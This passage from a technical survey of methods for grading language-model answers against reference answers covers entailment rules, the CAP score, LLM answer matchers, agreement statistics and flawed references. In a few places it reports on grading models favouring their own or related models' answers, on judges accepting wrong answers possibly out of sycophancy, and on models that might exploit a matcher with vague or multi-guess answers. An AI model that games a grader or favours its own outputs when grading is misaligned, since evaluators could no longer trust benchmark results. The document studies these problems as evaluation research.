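3. Set m to 1 if the answer contains the reference as a substring, and to 0 otherwise.
4. Compute z = w₁e + w₂m, then P = 1/(1 + exp(−z)), and accept the answer if P is above 0.5.

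The substring flag m helps when the classifier misses a fact inside a long reply, but it can also make the grader more likely to accept a denial such as "not Paris". Balamurali and Cheng fitted the weights w₁ and w₂ by logistic regression on 5,000 other questions from HotpotQA, a dataset whose questions require several facts. The printed formula can't be complete, because with positive weights z would never be negative and P would never fall below 0.5, so the grader would hardly ever reject anything. The fitted model presumably includes a negative constant.

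To test the grader, they built DIVER-QA, a set of 3,000 answers with human labels. The questions come from AdversarialQA, SQuAD, MedQA, HotpotQA and TriviaQA, with 120 from each. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, two sizes of Llama 3, Mixtral-8x7B and Phi-3-mini each answered all 600. Three annotators from a pool of five judged whether each answer matched the reference, and the majority vote set the label.

The table shows each grader's accuracy on DIVER-QA. The two error rates follow from the accuracy, F1 and correlation that the paper reports for each grader, but the paper does not state them. The reported figures also imply that about 73% of the answers were right.

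| Grader | Accuracy | Right answers rejected | Wrong answers accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Entailment plus substring flag | 84.5% | 17% | 12% |
| GPT-4o | 83.6% | 18% | 13% |
| Entailment alone | 83.6% | 19% | 9% |
| BEM | 82.3% | 13% | 32% |
| Token F1, threshold 0.5 | 28.5% | 98% | 0% |

A grader that accepted every answer would be 73% accurate, so these accuracies are less impressive than they look. Token F1 scored 28.5% because it rejected almost every answer, which is expected when replies are long. BEM was only slightly less accurate than GPT-4o, but it accepted nearly a third of the wrong answers, which fits its known tendency to accept answers with unsupported detail.

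The entailment grader graded only 27 more of the 3,000 answers correctly than GPT-4o, so the two were effectively tied. GPT-4o also had to reply with a single digit, without reasoning first. Even so, the tie is notable because the classifier is far smaller and cheaper to run. Adding the flag made the classifier accept about 46 more right answers and about 18 more wrong ones.

The paper's abstract and conclusion state instead that the method matches GPT-4o at 89.9% accuracy. That figure doesn't appear in any of the reported results, and the paper doesn't explain the difference. The 84.5% and 83.6% are more trustworthy because they are consistent with the F1 and correlation scores beside them.

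These results don't show whether one-way entailment is better than the either-direction rule, because each study tested its rule against labels made by a standard similar to that rule. The DIVER-QA annotators had to accept an answer if it conveyed the same message as the reference or correctly identified the name, place or number. Wang and colleagues told their labellers to accept vaguer answers to many questions.

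### CAP: one score from both directions

Yotkova, Kastreva and colleagues (2026), in *How Correct Is Your Answer?*, introduced CAP (Context-Aware Precision), which combines the two directions in a single score from 0 to 1. They first sort answers into eight classes ranked by quality. Exact, equivalent and alternative-correct answers share the top rank, followed by correct answers with valid extra information, partial answers, correct answers with false extra information, invalid answers and contradictory answers.

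CAP starts by rewriting the question and each answer as a statement. Let g be the statement with the reference and p the one with the model's answer. An entailment classifier then gives the probabilities of its three labels in each direction. The score for one direction, from a premise a to a hypothesis b, is

D(a → b) = P(entailment) + λ P(neutral),

and the full score is

CAP = α D(g → p) + (1 − α) D(p → g).

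Yotkova and colleagues set α to 0.85 and λ to 0.30 after trying several values on 1,000 held-out examples. This gives the reference-to-answer direction 85% of the weight and a neutral label 30% of the credit for entailment.

An ideal classifier would always give the correct label a probability of 1. With such a classifier, a partial answer that follows from the reference but does not entail it scores 0.85 × 1 + 0.15 × 0.30 = 0.895. A correct answer with valid extra detail entails the reference but does not follow from it, so it scores 0.85 × 0.30 + 0.15 × 1 = 0.405. "Nova Scotia, Canada" therefore gets more than twice the score of the fuller answer that names Oak Island.

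The table compares the idealised scores with the average CAP scores that Yotkova and colleagues report for each class. The idealised scores for an answer with a false addition apply when the reference contains nothing about the added claim.

| Class | Idealised score | Reported mean |
|---|---|---|
| Exact | 1 | 0.988 |
| Equivalent | 1 | 0.846 |
| Alternative-correct | 0.30 | 0.367 |
| Correct with valid extra detail | 0.405 | 0.501 |
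| Partial | 0.895 | 0.836 |
| Correct with false extra detail | 0.405 | 0.392 |
| Invalid | 0 to 0.30 | 0.130 |
| Contradictory | 0 | 0.032 |

CAP scores partial answers almost as high as equivalent ones and far above correct answers with valid extra detail, which should rank above partial answers. When the researchers compared individual partial answers with individual answers that had valid extra detail, CAP ranked the more detailed answer higher only 16% of the time, against 50% by chance. They attribute this to the heavy weight on the reference-to-answer direction. Alternative-correct answers, which are right but differ from the reference, also score far too low because neither text entails the other.

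Changing the weights would not solve the problem. With α below 0.5, an ideal classifier would put valid extra detail above partial answers. But the formula gives true and false additions the same score when the reference mentions neither, so no choice of α and λ can put partial answers between them, as intended. A grader needs some other way to tell whether an added claim is true, and the gap between 0.501 and 0.392 suggests that the classifier can do this to a small extent.

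Apart from these inversions, CAP follows the intended order better than the measures Yotkova and colleagues compared it with. On 7,827 test answers to school and university questions, CAP's rank correlation with the intended order was 0.60, while the next best, a translation measure called COMET, reached 0.27. CAP's averages put four of the 25 strictly ordered pairs of classes in the wrong order, and COMET's put nine. The comparison covered only measures of word overlap and similarity, not a language-model judge, BEM or a simple entailment rule, so it does not show whether CAP improves on the other graders in this section.

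A language model also wrote most of the test answers, each to fit a given class, and human annotators checked only 1,638 of the 8,827 answers in the full set. Yotkova and colleagues therefore also had people classify real answers from GPT-4o, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Qwen3-8B to 1,000 questions. In this test, the inversion between partial and more detailed answers appeared only for Gemini. GPT-4o gave 213 correct answers with valid extra detail, the kind CAP marks down, and only 37 partial ones. Its more detailed answers averaged 0.40, not far above the 0.26 for its invalid answers.

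### Choosing a rule

The two-way check is best for deciding whether two answers are interchangeable, as in clustering or removing duplicates from a list of references. It suits grading when the evaluator controls the length and precision of the answers. It will reject many correct free-form replies because they contain an extra fact.

"Answer entails reference" is a better default for grading long replies to questions with a specific answer. It should be combined with a check that the reply contains nothing misleading, which is Bulian and colleagues' second condition. That check has to catch hedges such as "Brazil and Italy", and it needs another source of facts to judge claims that the reference doesn't mention.

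The either-direction rule suits datasets whose references are often more precise than their questions require. It needs conditions to keep out trivial answers, hedges and incomplete lists. For example, the grading prompt in *The Curious Case of Factual (Mis)Alignment between LLMs' Short- and Long-Form Answers* (2025) allows a more general answer only if it still answers the question and the question doesn't require something specific. *Judging Against the Reference* (2026) gives some answers a third label, "not attempted". Its prompt uses this label for the answer "more than 50k" when the reference gives a paper's citation count as "120k", although the reference entails that answer.

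Checking only whether the reference entails the answer favors vague answers, so it is a poor test of correctness. It is more useful for checking that a text makes no claims beyond its source, as Chen and colleagues did when they used a sentence from a passage as the premise.

When a question asks for a list, matching the items one by one is better. Gupta and colleagues use an F1 score that works like token F1 but counts list items instead of words. An answer with three of the four correct items and one wrong item has a precision, recall and F1 of 0.75. None of the four entailment rules would accept this answer, because neither list contains the other.

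Partial credit is worth the extra work when systems differ in how precisely they answer. Yona and colleagues score accuracy and informativeness separately, which is easier to interpret than a single blended score, since blending can hide an inversion like CAP's. A simpler option is to record the direction of each mismatch. *Specificity-aware reinforcement learning for fine-grained open-world classification* (2026) does this for image labels by asking a language model to choose among six categories, including "less specific", "generic" (much broader) and "more specific". An evaluator who keeps such labels, or the results of both entailment tests, can calculate a model's accuracy under all four rules without regrading the answers.

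## Asking a language model whether an answer matches the reference

An entailment rule fixes in advance which differences between an answer and the reference matter. An evaluator can instead show a language model the question, the reference and the answer, and ask whether the answer matches the reference. This procedure is called answer matching, and the grading model is called the matcher.

Farquhar and colleagues graded their sentence-length answers this way, but used token F1 with a threshold of 0.5 for short phrases. They gave GPT-4 the question, the "expected answer" and the "proposed answer", and asked whether the two answers meant the same thing in the context of the question. They allowed only a yes or no reply. If a dataset had several references, they listed them all and asked whether the proposed answer matched any of them. They also compared the grades with human judgments, and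 chose GPT-4 because it gave the best results.

### One question instead of two

Asking a language model whether two answers mean the same thing is in principle the same as the two-way check, but the matching prompt takes one call instead of two. The difference grows with the number of references, since five references could require ten entailment calls but still only one matching call.

A yes or no does not show the direction of a mismatch. Two entailment calls would show that the answer "1 October 1998" is more precise than the reference "in 1998". A matcher's "no" could mean that the answer was too detailed, too vague or wrong. A "yes" could mean that the answer was a paraphrase, or that the model accepted the answer despite a difference. The prompt contains no rule for such cases, so the model may treat similar ones differently.

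### What the prompt has to settle

More recent prompts include explicit rules. Chandak, Goel and colleagues (2025), in *Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation*, gave their matchers these:

- The answer must contain at least as much information as the reference, in any wording.
- It may be more specific, such as "Labrador" for "dog", or include additional correct answers.
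- A numerical answer must be within 1% of the reference. The error is the difference between the two numbers divided by their mean.
- The matcher should check only whether the answer matches, not whether it is correct.

The matcher reasons step by step, then outputs 1 for a match and 0 otherwise. The first two rules in effect require the answer to entail the reference, so they have the same weakness as an entailment check in that direction. Additional answers are supposed to be correct, but the last rule bars the matcher from checking whether they are.

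*AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) used a longer prompt with four labels. The benchmark, from the testing firm Artificial Analysis, has 6,000 difficult factual questions and measures both what models know and whether they decline to answer when they don't know. The grader labels each answer correct, partially correct, incorrect or not attempted. If c answers out of n are correct and i are incorrect, the model's score is 100(c − i)/n, so a partially correct answer counts the same as no answer.

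Many of the rules in this prompt let an answer omit details that a strict entailment test might require. "San Francisco" is correct when the reference is "San Francisco, California", because the question asks only for a city. "Michelle" is enough when the question asks for the name of Barack Obama's wife. The grader should also overlook misspelled names and different variable names in code. But version and section numbers must match exactly, so "1.5" is incorrect when the reference is "1.5.0".

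For quantities, Jackson and colleagues require an answer to be correct to the last significant figure of the reference. The table shows their labels for four examples and the results of the 1% rule on the same numbers.

| Reference | Answer | Label in AA-Omniscience | 1% rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 million | 100.2 million | correct | accepts |
| 28 (million) | 28.1 million | partially correct | accepts |
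| 24.8 | 25 | partially correct | accepts |
| 1.73 m | 1.75 | correct | rejects |

The first two answers both add a decimal place to the reference, but they have different labels. The fourth breaks the rule about significant figures. Jackson and colleagues included it to show that an answer may leave out the unit, and apparently overlooked the wrong digit. A matcher that learns from these examples could reasonably label "50.1" either way when the reference is "50".

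The 1% rule is more consistent but can be far too lenient. The years 1998 and 1999 differ by only 0.05%, so the rule would accept one for the other if the matcher treated a year as a numerical answer. A capable model probably wouldn't treat it that way, but the prompt leaves this to the model's judgment.

### Judging without a reference

People use the term "LLM-as-a-judge" for two different tasks. In answer matching, the model sees the question and the reference, and decides whether the answer is equivalent to the reference. When the model isn't shown a reference, it has to decide whether the answer is one of the correct ones.

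Chandak and colleagues argue that matching an answer to a reference is usually easier than grading without one, because the model doesn't need to be able to answer the question. If the reference for a physics problem is 1,500 m, the model can accept "1.5 km" by converting the units. Without the reference, it has to solve the problem itself or find a mistake in the solution it is grading.

They also tested how hard it is to judge answers without a reference, using multiple-choice versions of two benchmarks. They showed models each option separately and asked whether it was correct. A model passed a question only if it accepted the right option and rejected all the others. Models passed about as many questions as they could answer without seeing the options, and smaller models did somewhat worse at judging than at answering. A model that can't answer a question is therefore often a poor judge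 of other models' answers to it.

The argument fails for some questions with many correct answers. Suppose a question asks for a graph (a set of points joined by lines) that contains a cycle. A short program can check whether an answer has a cycle. Matching is much less suitable. A triangle and a square are both correct, but a matcher with the triangle as its reference would reject the square. To avoid this, the dataset would have to list every acceptable graph.

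Even with a complete list, the matcher would have to decide whether the answer was a graph on the list with its points renamed. This is the graph isomorphism problem. Chandak and colleagues call it NP-hard, which is probably too strong, but a test for it is certainly harder to program than a search for a cycle. It can also be hard to tell whether two proofs are equivalent.

### Why raw agreement misleads

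Researchers test a matcher by comparing its labels with trusted ones, usually from people. The simplest measure is the share of answers on which the labels agree, but a grader that accepted every answer would have scored about 73% on DIVER-QA.

Scott's π corrects for the agreement that two graders would reach by chance. Let Pₒ be the observed agreement and a the average of the two graders' acceptance rates. If both graders accepted answers at random at the rate a, they would agree with probability

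Pₑ = a² + (1 − a)².

Scott's π is the observed agreement beyond this level, as a share of the most that was possible:

π = (Pₒ − Pₑ)/(1 − Pₑ).

π is 1 for perfect agreement, 0 for chance-level agreement, and negative for agreement below chance. On DIVER-QA, a grader that accepts every answer would get a π of about −0.16.

Now suppose that two graders each accept 90 out of 100 answers and agree on 88. Pₑ is 0.81 + 0.01 = 0.82, so π is 0.06/0.18, or only 0.33, despite the 88% agreement. It is low because the graders often disagree about which answers to reject. Both accept 84 answers, but of the ten that each rejects, the other rejects only four. If each had accepted 50 answers, the same 88% agreement would give a π of 0.76.

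Many studies instead report Cohen's κ, which calculates chance agreement from each grader's own acceptance rate. The two measures are nearly equal when the graders accept similar numbers of answers, but κ is higher when the numbers differ. If two graders each accept 80 out of 100 answers and agree on how to grade 80 of them, π and κ are both 0.375. If one accepts 70 and the other 90, with the same level of agreement, π stays at 0.375 but κ rises to 0.41. Chandak and colleagues preferred π because a grader should not score better for accepting too many answers.

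The correction matters in practice too. In *Evaluating Large Language Model Raters for German Open-Response Clinical Questions*, Philipp, Fassbender and colleagues (2026) had ten physicians grade answers from several models. On average, two physicians agreed on 89.1% of the answers from Gemma 3 4B, a small model, and on 82.9% of those from the larger Gemma 3 27B. But κ was lower for the small model, at 0.62 compared with 0.66. Only about 14% of the small model's answers were right, so two physicians would often have agreed just by rejecting most of them.

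### How matchers compared with other methods

Chandak and colleagues first tested grading methods on the hardest problems in MATH, a set of competition mathematics questions. They used answers from Qwen2.5-7B, a 7-billion-parameter model. A rule-based program can check mathematical expressions against the reference, so the researchers had reliable labels without human graders. The problems also come in a multiple-choice version.

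| Method | Scott's π |
|---|---|
| Answer matching, DeepSeek v3 (671 billion parameters) | 0.98 |
| Answer matching, Qwen3 (1.7 billion parameters) | 0.97 |
| Judging without a reference, DeepSeek v3 | 0.72 |
| Multiple choice, each option judged separately | 0.43 |
| Multiple choice, all options shown | 0.26 |
| Multiple choice, option with the highest probability | 0.07 |

The two DeepSeek results are the most useful comparison, because the same model graded the same answers both times. Giving it the reference raised π from 0.72 to 0.98. A model about 400 times smaller did almost as well when it was also given the reference.

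Ordinary multiple choice agreed poorly with the correct labels. In 85% of the disagreements, the model picked the right option for a problem it couldn't solve without options. Judging each option separately gave an accuracy of about 50%, close to the 52% from answer matching, but its agreement with the correct labels was only π = 0.43. The method gave credit for some problems the model couldn't solve without options and withheld it for about as many that the model could solve, so the errors largely cancelled out in the average.

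However, MATH is an easy test for a matcher because a program can already grade its answers. The researchers therefore turned to two benchmarks with answers in ordinary language. MMLU-Pro covers many academic subjects, and GPQA-Diamond contains 198 very difficult science questions. Both are normally multiple choice, but four models (GPT-4o, DeepSeek v3, Llama 4 Maverick and Qwen3-32B) answered without seeing the options, and the correct option became the reference.

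Two of the researchers independently graded about 800 answers from each benchmark. They used web searches and calculators, and took about a minute on each MMLU-Pro question and five minutes on each GPQA-Diamond question, which had four answers to grade. They also rated whether each question was specific enough to answer without its options and had only one right answer. They kept the questions that both rated well on these points, 493 from MMLU-Pro and 126 from GPQA-Diamond.

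On these questions, DeepSeek v3 and Llama 4 Scout agreed with a human grader about as well as the two human graders agreed with each other. Small Qwen3 models came close. Models judging without a reference did worse. The strongest of these were DeepSeek v3 and OpenAI's o4-mini, and more than 80% of their errors were accepting wrong answers. Chandak and colleagues suggest that this may be related to sycophancy, the tendency of chat models to agree with people. A simpler explanation is that a plausible wrong answer is hard to reject without knowing the right one.

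The test somewhat favoured matching. Few people know enough to judge such a wide range of expert questions unaided, so the human graders compared each answer with the reference, as the matchers did. If a reference was wrong, a judge that correctly disagreed with it lost marks. Removing questions with several right answers reduced this problem, but it also removed many questions from law, psychology and history. The remaining questions were more often scientific or technical, and such questions are more likely to have numerical answers.

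Switching from multiple choice to answer matching also changed how models ranked. GPT-4.1 Nano, GPT-4o Mini and Claude 3.5 Haiku moved up. Gemma 3 27B and a version of Llama 70B trained on DeepSeek R1's outputs fell considerably on MMLU-Pro, and WizardLM 2 and Llama 4 Scout fell on GPQA-Diamond. Scores on GPQA-Diamond dropped by more than 20%, leaving the best model at about 60%. Answering without options is also harder, so grading was not the only cause. Changing only the matcher, to DeepSeek v3, Llama 4 Scout or Qwen3-4B, caused no statistically significant changes in ranking.

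The experiments did not test whether a model could exploit a matcher, for instance by giving vague answers or several answers at once. The results also don't cover questions with several different right answers, or tasks such as translation, summarization and proof writing. When a model reasoned before answering, the matcher received only the final answer, so the results provide little evidence about how well a matcher can find a right answer inside a long reply.

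### Newer measurements

Two more recent studies checked a matcher against people. Chauhan, Gyanchandani and Bouchard (2026), in *When Do Supervised UQ Ensembles Improve LLM Hallucination Detection?*, used Gemini 2.5 Flash to grade short answers in mathematics, reading comprehension and factual question answering. Yu, Qi and colleagues (2025), in *SciEGQA*, tested models on questions about scientific papers and used a majority vote of five matchers. Philipp and colleagues tested a related method, giving nine models the same grading task as the physicians. Their graders saw a reference only as guidance and had to judge whether an answer was medically correct.

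| Study | Grader | Answers checked | Agreement with people | Cohen's κ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chauhan and colleagues | Gemini 2.5 Flash | 400 | 98.8% and 96.2% | 0.97 and 0.93 |
| Yu and colleagues | Five models, majority vote | 200 | 92.0% | 0.80 |
| Philipp and colleagues | Gemini 3 Flash | about 1,000 | 87.8% | 0.69 |
| Philipp and colleagues | Gemini 2.5 Flash | about 1,000 | 83.6% | 0.60 |

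The two figures for Chauhan and colleagues show the matcher's agreement with each of two human annotators, who agreed with each other at a κ of 0.95. The matcher therefore agreed with each annotator about as well as they agreed with each other. The annotators compared answers with the reference, so this result concerns matching and not factual correctness.

Gemini 2.5 Flash appears in two of the studies, and its κ fell from at least 0.93 to 0.60. Part of the difference comes from the questions, since the physicians also disagreed more. Each physician was compared with the majority of the other nine, and the average κ was 0.71, which Gemini 3 Flash nearly reached. The graders also had a harder task. Qwen3-4B came close to human graders at matching answers in the tests by Chandak and colleagues, but its κ here was only 0.44. This fits the argument that small models can match answers well but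 lack the knowledge to judge them, although the German text and the medical subject may also have contributed.

### Wording, labels and repeated runs

The form of the reply can change which errors a matcher makes. In *When Answer Evaluation Misleads Confidence Selection*, Feng, Zhang and Chen (2026) gave DeepSeek V4.1 Flash the same answers and references with three different prompts, which asked for a binary verdict, a five-point rating and a score between 0 and 1. They compared the results with human labels of whether each answer was factually correct. The error on wrong answers is the average score the grader gave, and the error on right answers is the average shortfall from full marks.

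| Reply | Error on wrong answers | Error on right answers | Average of the two |
|---|---|---|---|
| Binary verdict | 0.027 | 0.198 | 0.112 |
| Five-point scale | 0.071 | 0.161 | 0.116 |
| Score from 0 to 1 | 0.062 | 0.169 | 0.116 |

The average error hardly changed, but the binary prompt gave much less credit to wrong answers and rejected more right ones. All three were too strict overall, partly because a matcher can only accept what the references cover.

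Feng and colleagues also graded 998 answers twice with each prompt. The two binary verdicts differed for about 1.8% of the answers. In earlier tests on other answers, the least repeatable labels were "cannot judge" and intermediate ones such as "partial" or "less precise than the reference". Between 79% and 89% of the answers labelled "cannot judge" were correct, so an evaluator who drops them would mostly discard correct answers. The intermediate labels can show the direction of a mismatch, but an evaluator who relies on them should run the grader more than once.

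### Choosing one matcher or several

Jackson and colleagues chose the grader for AA-Omniscience by comparing four candidates' grades with human grades. Gemini 2.5 Flash, with reasoning turned on, agreed most closely with the human grades, ahead of GPT-5, gpt-oss-120b and Qwen3-235B. The paper doesn't report how large the differences were. The result still shows that the most capable model overall isn't necessarily the best matcher for a given prompt.

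Using a single matcher is common. In *CorpusQA*, Lu, Li and colleagues (2026) tested models on questions about collections of up to 10 million tokens of text and had DeepSeek v3 decide whether each answer was equivalent to the reference. Many of the reference answers are numbers, percentages or names, which models can write in several forms.

Yu and colleagues used five matchers from different developers to reduce the influence of any one model's bias. Each received the question, the reference and the answer, and labeled the answer "correct" or "incorrect". The answer counted as correct if at least three matchers labeled it correct.

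A panel like this helps most when its members make different mistakes. If each of the five were right 90% of the time and their errors were independent, the majority would be right 99% of the time. Agreement with people was 92%. With independent errors, this would mean each matcher was right only about 77% of the time, which seems too low for models like GPT-5. More likely, the matchers often made the same mistakes, or some answers were borderline enough that people would disagree about them too.

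Philipp and colleagues also found little benefit from voting. They tried every panel of three, five or seven graders drawn from their seven strongest models. The best panel had a κ of 0.695, compared with 0.694 for Gemini 3 Flash alone, even though they chose and measured the panel on the same answers.

### Do matchers favour their own answers?

Self-preference is a grader's tendency to rate its own answers, or those of closely related models, too favourably. It would be a serious problem for a benchmark that ranks models. The evidence on whether matchers have it is mixed.

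Chandak and colleagues saw no sign of self-preference in their three matchers. Chauhan and colleagues also found none, because Gemini 2.5 Flash's grades matched people's equally well on its own answers and on GPT-4o's, with a κ of 0.95 for each. But this is weak evidence, because a κ of 0.95 leaves only about five disagreements in 200 answers, too few to show whether most of the errors on Gemini's own answers were wrong answers marked correct.

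In the medical study, four of the five models that graded their own answers accepted them more often than graders from other model families did, by 7.9 to 16.3 percentage points. The fifth, Qwen3-4B, accepted its own answers less often, by 4.4 points. Graders were also usually more favourable to related models. These comparisons do not separate self-preference from general leniency, because a model that accepts too many answers from all models would also accept more of its own than other graders would.

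The references in that study were only guidance, which may have left more room for self-preference. A model that has learned something false will give the wrong answer and then, as a judge, accept it. A matcher that follows the reference should still reject that answer. But *MLLM-as-a-Judge Exhibits Model Preference Bias* (2026), which tested models that process images as well as text, found some self-preference in every model even with a reference, although GPT-4o showed relatively little. In most cases, adding the reference significantly changed the size of the bias.

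Some benchmarks grade answers with a model they also rank, or with one from the same family. AA-Omniscience ranks its own grader, Gemini 2.5 Flash, and SciEGQA's grading panel includes models from the same families as several that it evaluates. The simplest precaution is to use a matcher from a family that isn't being ranked. If that isn't possible, the evaluator can grade a sample by hand and count false acceptances separately for each model. The evaluator can then tell self-preference from general leniency by checking whether the matcher accepts its own wrong answers at a higher rate than other models' wrong answers.

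## When matching the reference is not the same as being right

Even a matcher that judged sameness of meaning perfectly would show only whether an answer agrees with the reference. To conclude that the answer is right or wrong, an evaluator needs three premises:

- The reference is correct.
- No other answer is correct, apart from paraphrases of the reference.
- The model's answer commits to one claim.

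An answer is right if and only if it matches the reference, provided that the reference is correct, no different answer is also right, and the answer makes exactly one claim. If the reference is wrong, even a perfect matcher rejects right answers and accepts answers that repeat the mistake. If the reference is correct but other right answers exist, the matcher rejects those too. If an answer makes several claims, or none, its label depends on a convention.

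*The Labeling Problem in Hallucination Detection Benchmarks* (2026) recommends that benchmark papers specify whether their labels measure factual correctness or agreement with a reference.

### Wrong and outdated references

Wei, Nguyen and colleagues (2024) introduced SimpleQA in *Measuring short-form factuality in large language models* and estimated its error rate. They had kept a question only if two people independently gave the same answer. A third person then answered 1,000 of the 4,326 questions, and a ChatGPT grader marked 56 answers wrong. The researchers found that 15 of these were the grader's mistakes, 13 were the third person's, and 28 revealed problems with the data. They therefore estimated the error rate at about 3%. This method cannot detect an error if all three people gave the same wrong answer.

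Later audits used other methods. Haas, Yona and colleagues (2025), in *SimpleQA Verified*, compared some of SimpleQA's references with web sources. *Evaluating Persistent Calibration under Evolving Model Knowledge* (2026) reports a manual check of 100 TriviaQA questions. *Jais 3* (2026) audited 15 benchmark sets used to test an Arabic language model. In a pilot study, Feng and colleagues examined the reference lists for 52 questions.

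| Audit | Items | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Wei and colleagues | 1,000 | about 3% had faulty data |
| Haas and colleagues | 1,218 | 11.9% removed over conflicting sources or ambiguity |
| *Evaluating Persistent Calibration under Evolving Model Knowledge* | 100 | 3 references wrong, 5 incomplete |
| *Jais 3* | 69,168 | 5.3% removed, from 0.6% to 18.2% depending on the set |
| Feng and colleagues | 52 | 11 lists partly wrong, 3 unresolved |

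These rates are not directly comparable. Haas and colleagues had already favoured questions that three leading models all got wrong. A wrong reference can make every model appear to fail, so their 11.9% probably overstates the rate for SimpleQA as a whole. The *Jais 3* audit covered only items that at least one strong model got wrong, so it would miss a bad reference that every model matched.

Wrong references also make up a larger share of a model's apparent errors than of the dataset. In the TriviaQA check, all three wrong references were among 25 sampled questions on which the model's answers had been marked incorrect. This share will tend to grow as models make fewer real mistakes.

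Errors can also spread from one dataset to another. *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory* (2026) found that later benchmarks built from GSM8K and MMLU-Pro contained mistakes from the originals, sometimes repeated across many generated variants.

A reference can also become outdated. In tests by Feng and colleagues, one system correctly answered Columbus when asked for the largest city in Ohio. The reference list still gave Cleveland, so a perfect matcher would reject "Columbus" and accept "Cleveland". Wei and colleagues tried to prevent this by requiring questions whose answers would not change. For example, a question about a character's partner in a television series had to specify the season.

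### Questions with several right answers

Suppose the question is "Name three cities in Europe" and the reference is "Paris, Rome and Madrid". The answer "Berlin, Vienna and Prague" is also right, but neither list entails the other, so a better entailment tester or matcher would only reject the answer more reliably. For the same reason, CAP gave low scores to right answers that differed from the reference.

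Ambiguous questions cause the same problem. Wei and colleagues give the example of asking where Barack and Michelle Obama met, which can be answered correctly with "Chicago" or the name of a law firm. In the question about Silesia, the "other state" that ruled it could be Greater Moravia, the early Polish state or the Holy Roman Empire, depending on the period.

Feng and colleagues measured the combined effect of such gaps and of wrong references. They had new annotators fact-check, without seeing the references, answers that Wang and colleagues' labellers had graded against references in 2023. They estimate that about 30% of the answers marked incorrect were factually right, and about 4% of those marked correct were factually wrong. The original labels came from people, so better automatic matching would not have removed this discrepancy.

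One remedy is to list several references and accept a match with any of them. This works when someone can find all the right answers. Extra spellings of the same answer do not help. The Ohio list, for example, included a misspelling of Cleveland but not Columbus. For the question about European cities, just 100 cities give 161,700 possible sets of three, so it is easier to list the cities and check that the answer names three different ones.

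Accepting any match also doesn't show whether the model noticed that a question was ambiguous. Saparina and Lapata therefore ask models for a set of answers, one for each reading. They pair the model's answers with the references one to one, choosing the pairing with the highest total similarity S. If the model gives p answers and there are r references, then

recall = S/r and precision = S/p.

If similarity is 1 for a match and 0 otherwise, a model that gives only Greater Moravia and the Holy Roman Empire for the Silesia question has a recall of 2/3 and a precision of 1. Saparina and Lapata use recall as the training reward for ambiguous questions and precision for unambiguous ones, which discourages a model from inventing extra readings.

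Listing references at several levels of detail, as Yona and colleagues do, fixes a narrower problem. It can make "Melbourne" acceptable when the reference is one of its suburbs, but it does not help with "Columbus". For numbers, an evaluator can specify an acceptable range. Haas and colleagues set one for each numerical question, usually requiring an exact answer for small counts and allowing about 1% either side for medium-sized quantities and about 5% for very large ones. This change alone raised Gemini 2.5 Pro's score from 56.5 to 58.4 on the same 1,073 questions. Some ranges seem too generous. For a question about the exact number of visitors to Edinburgh Castle in 2018, the range is 2,006,000 to 2,217,157.

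The remaining remedy is to rewrite or remove questions without a unique answer. Wei and colleagues required questions to ask "which city" or "which company" instead of "where". Jackson and colleagues changed "Which case addressed remoteness of damage in contract law?" to ask for a Privy Council case decided in 2020. They removed questions they could not fix, such as one about a copper mine's output at a given price. *The FACTS Leaderboard* (Cheng, Jacovi and colleagues, 2025) required each question in its test of models' memory to ask for a single fact.

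Removing questions with more than one right answer is the most reliable way to fix grading, but it changes what the benchmark measures. Chandak and colleagues' filter, for example, shifted the mix of subjects towards science and technology. Wei and colleagues also note that success on short questions with one answer may not carry over to long replies full of facts. Rewriting a question is therefore better than removing it when the new version still tests the same knowledge.

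### Answers that hedge, refuse or reject the question

Graders can disagree about a hedged answer even when they agree on the facts. Suppose a model is asked to name Barack Obama's children and answers that they are either Malia and Sasha, Malia and Jackie, or Joey and Malia. The original SimpleQA prompt gives this as an example of an incorrect answer. The SimpleQA Verified prompt labels nearly the same answer "not attempted", though its version adds that the model isn't sure. The table also applies two other published rules to this answer.

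| Rule | Label or score | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Wei and colleagues | incorrect | some candidates contradict the reference |
| Haas and colleagues | not attempted | the answer never settles on one candidate |
| Jackson and colleagues | incorrect | "not attempted" covers only replies that give no answer |
| Feng and colleagues | between 0.225 and 0.325 out of 1 | several candidates without a choice receive a low score |

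Haas and colleagues wanted to keep models from benefiting from listing guesses. But their label is milder than the original, since a model that lists guesses now does no worse than one that says it doesn't know. Both prompts accept a hedge that commits to the right answer, such as a reply that most people would say Malia and Sasha but that the model would have to check.

The choice of label matters most for models that often decline to commit to an answer. In Haas and colleagues' results, Claude Opus 4 attempted 35.5% of the questions. Its score was 28.3, the harmonic mean of its accuracy on all questions (19.2%) and on those it attempted (54.1%). If the grader had counted every unattempted question as incorrect, the score would have been 19.2. The 9.1-point difference is an upper limit on the effect of the label, because many of the replies to those questions were probably plain refusals,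 which both prompts label "not attempted".

Even refusals can be hard to tell apart from wrong answers. One question asks how many years a character in the series *Severance* worked in a department, and the reference answer is 7. A model replied that the series doesn't give the exact number, which could be a refusal or a false claim about the series. When Haas and colleagues ran the original grader ten times on each answer, its labels for replies like this often varied. They added examples to the prompt so that the grader would consistently label such replies "not attempted".

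Some questions have a false premise, and the right response is to reject it. For example, Marie Curie won two Nobel Prizes, so no date is a correct answer to when she won her third. *FreshLLMs* (2023) gives credit on such questions only if the answer points out the false premise. An evaluator also needs to check that models don't reject true premises. *Don't 'Well, Actually' Me Unless You Know What You're Talking About* (2026) grades the two kinds of question on separate scales from 0 to 5. An answer that clearly says the premise is false scores at least 4 if the premise is false, but only 1 if the premise is true.

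Long answers often make many claims, so a list of required facts works better than one reference. For questions about images, Cheng and colleagues accept an answer only if it covers the essential facts and contradicts nothing in the list, the image or common knowledge. One description of a mural covered all four essential facts but failed because it said the artist's name was in white when it was in black. This kind of grading is harder to automate than matching short answers. Measured against human labels, the automatic grader had F1 scores of 72.3 for coverage and 78.2 for contradictions, averaged over positive and negative cases.

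### What exact match rejects

When a question comes with a passage, an evaluator can check a mismatched answer against the passage. *SAGE-QA* (Sekharan, Umapathy and Phadke, 2026) did this for 10,000 questions from SQuAD 2.0, about half of them labelled unanswerable. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro answered from the passages or abstained. GPT-6 Luna then ran two tests on each answer that failed exact match. In the first, it saw only the references and the answer, and judged whether they were mutually equivalent. In the second, it saw the passage, question and answer, and judged whether the answer was complete and supported by the passage. An answer passed if it scored at least 0.95 out of 1.

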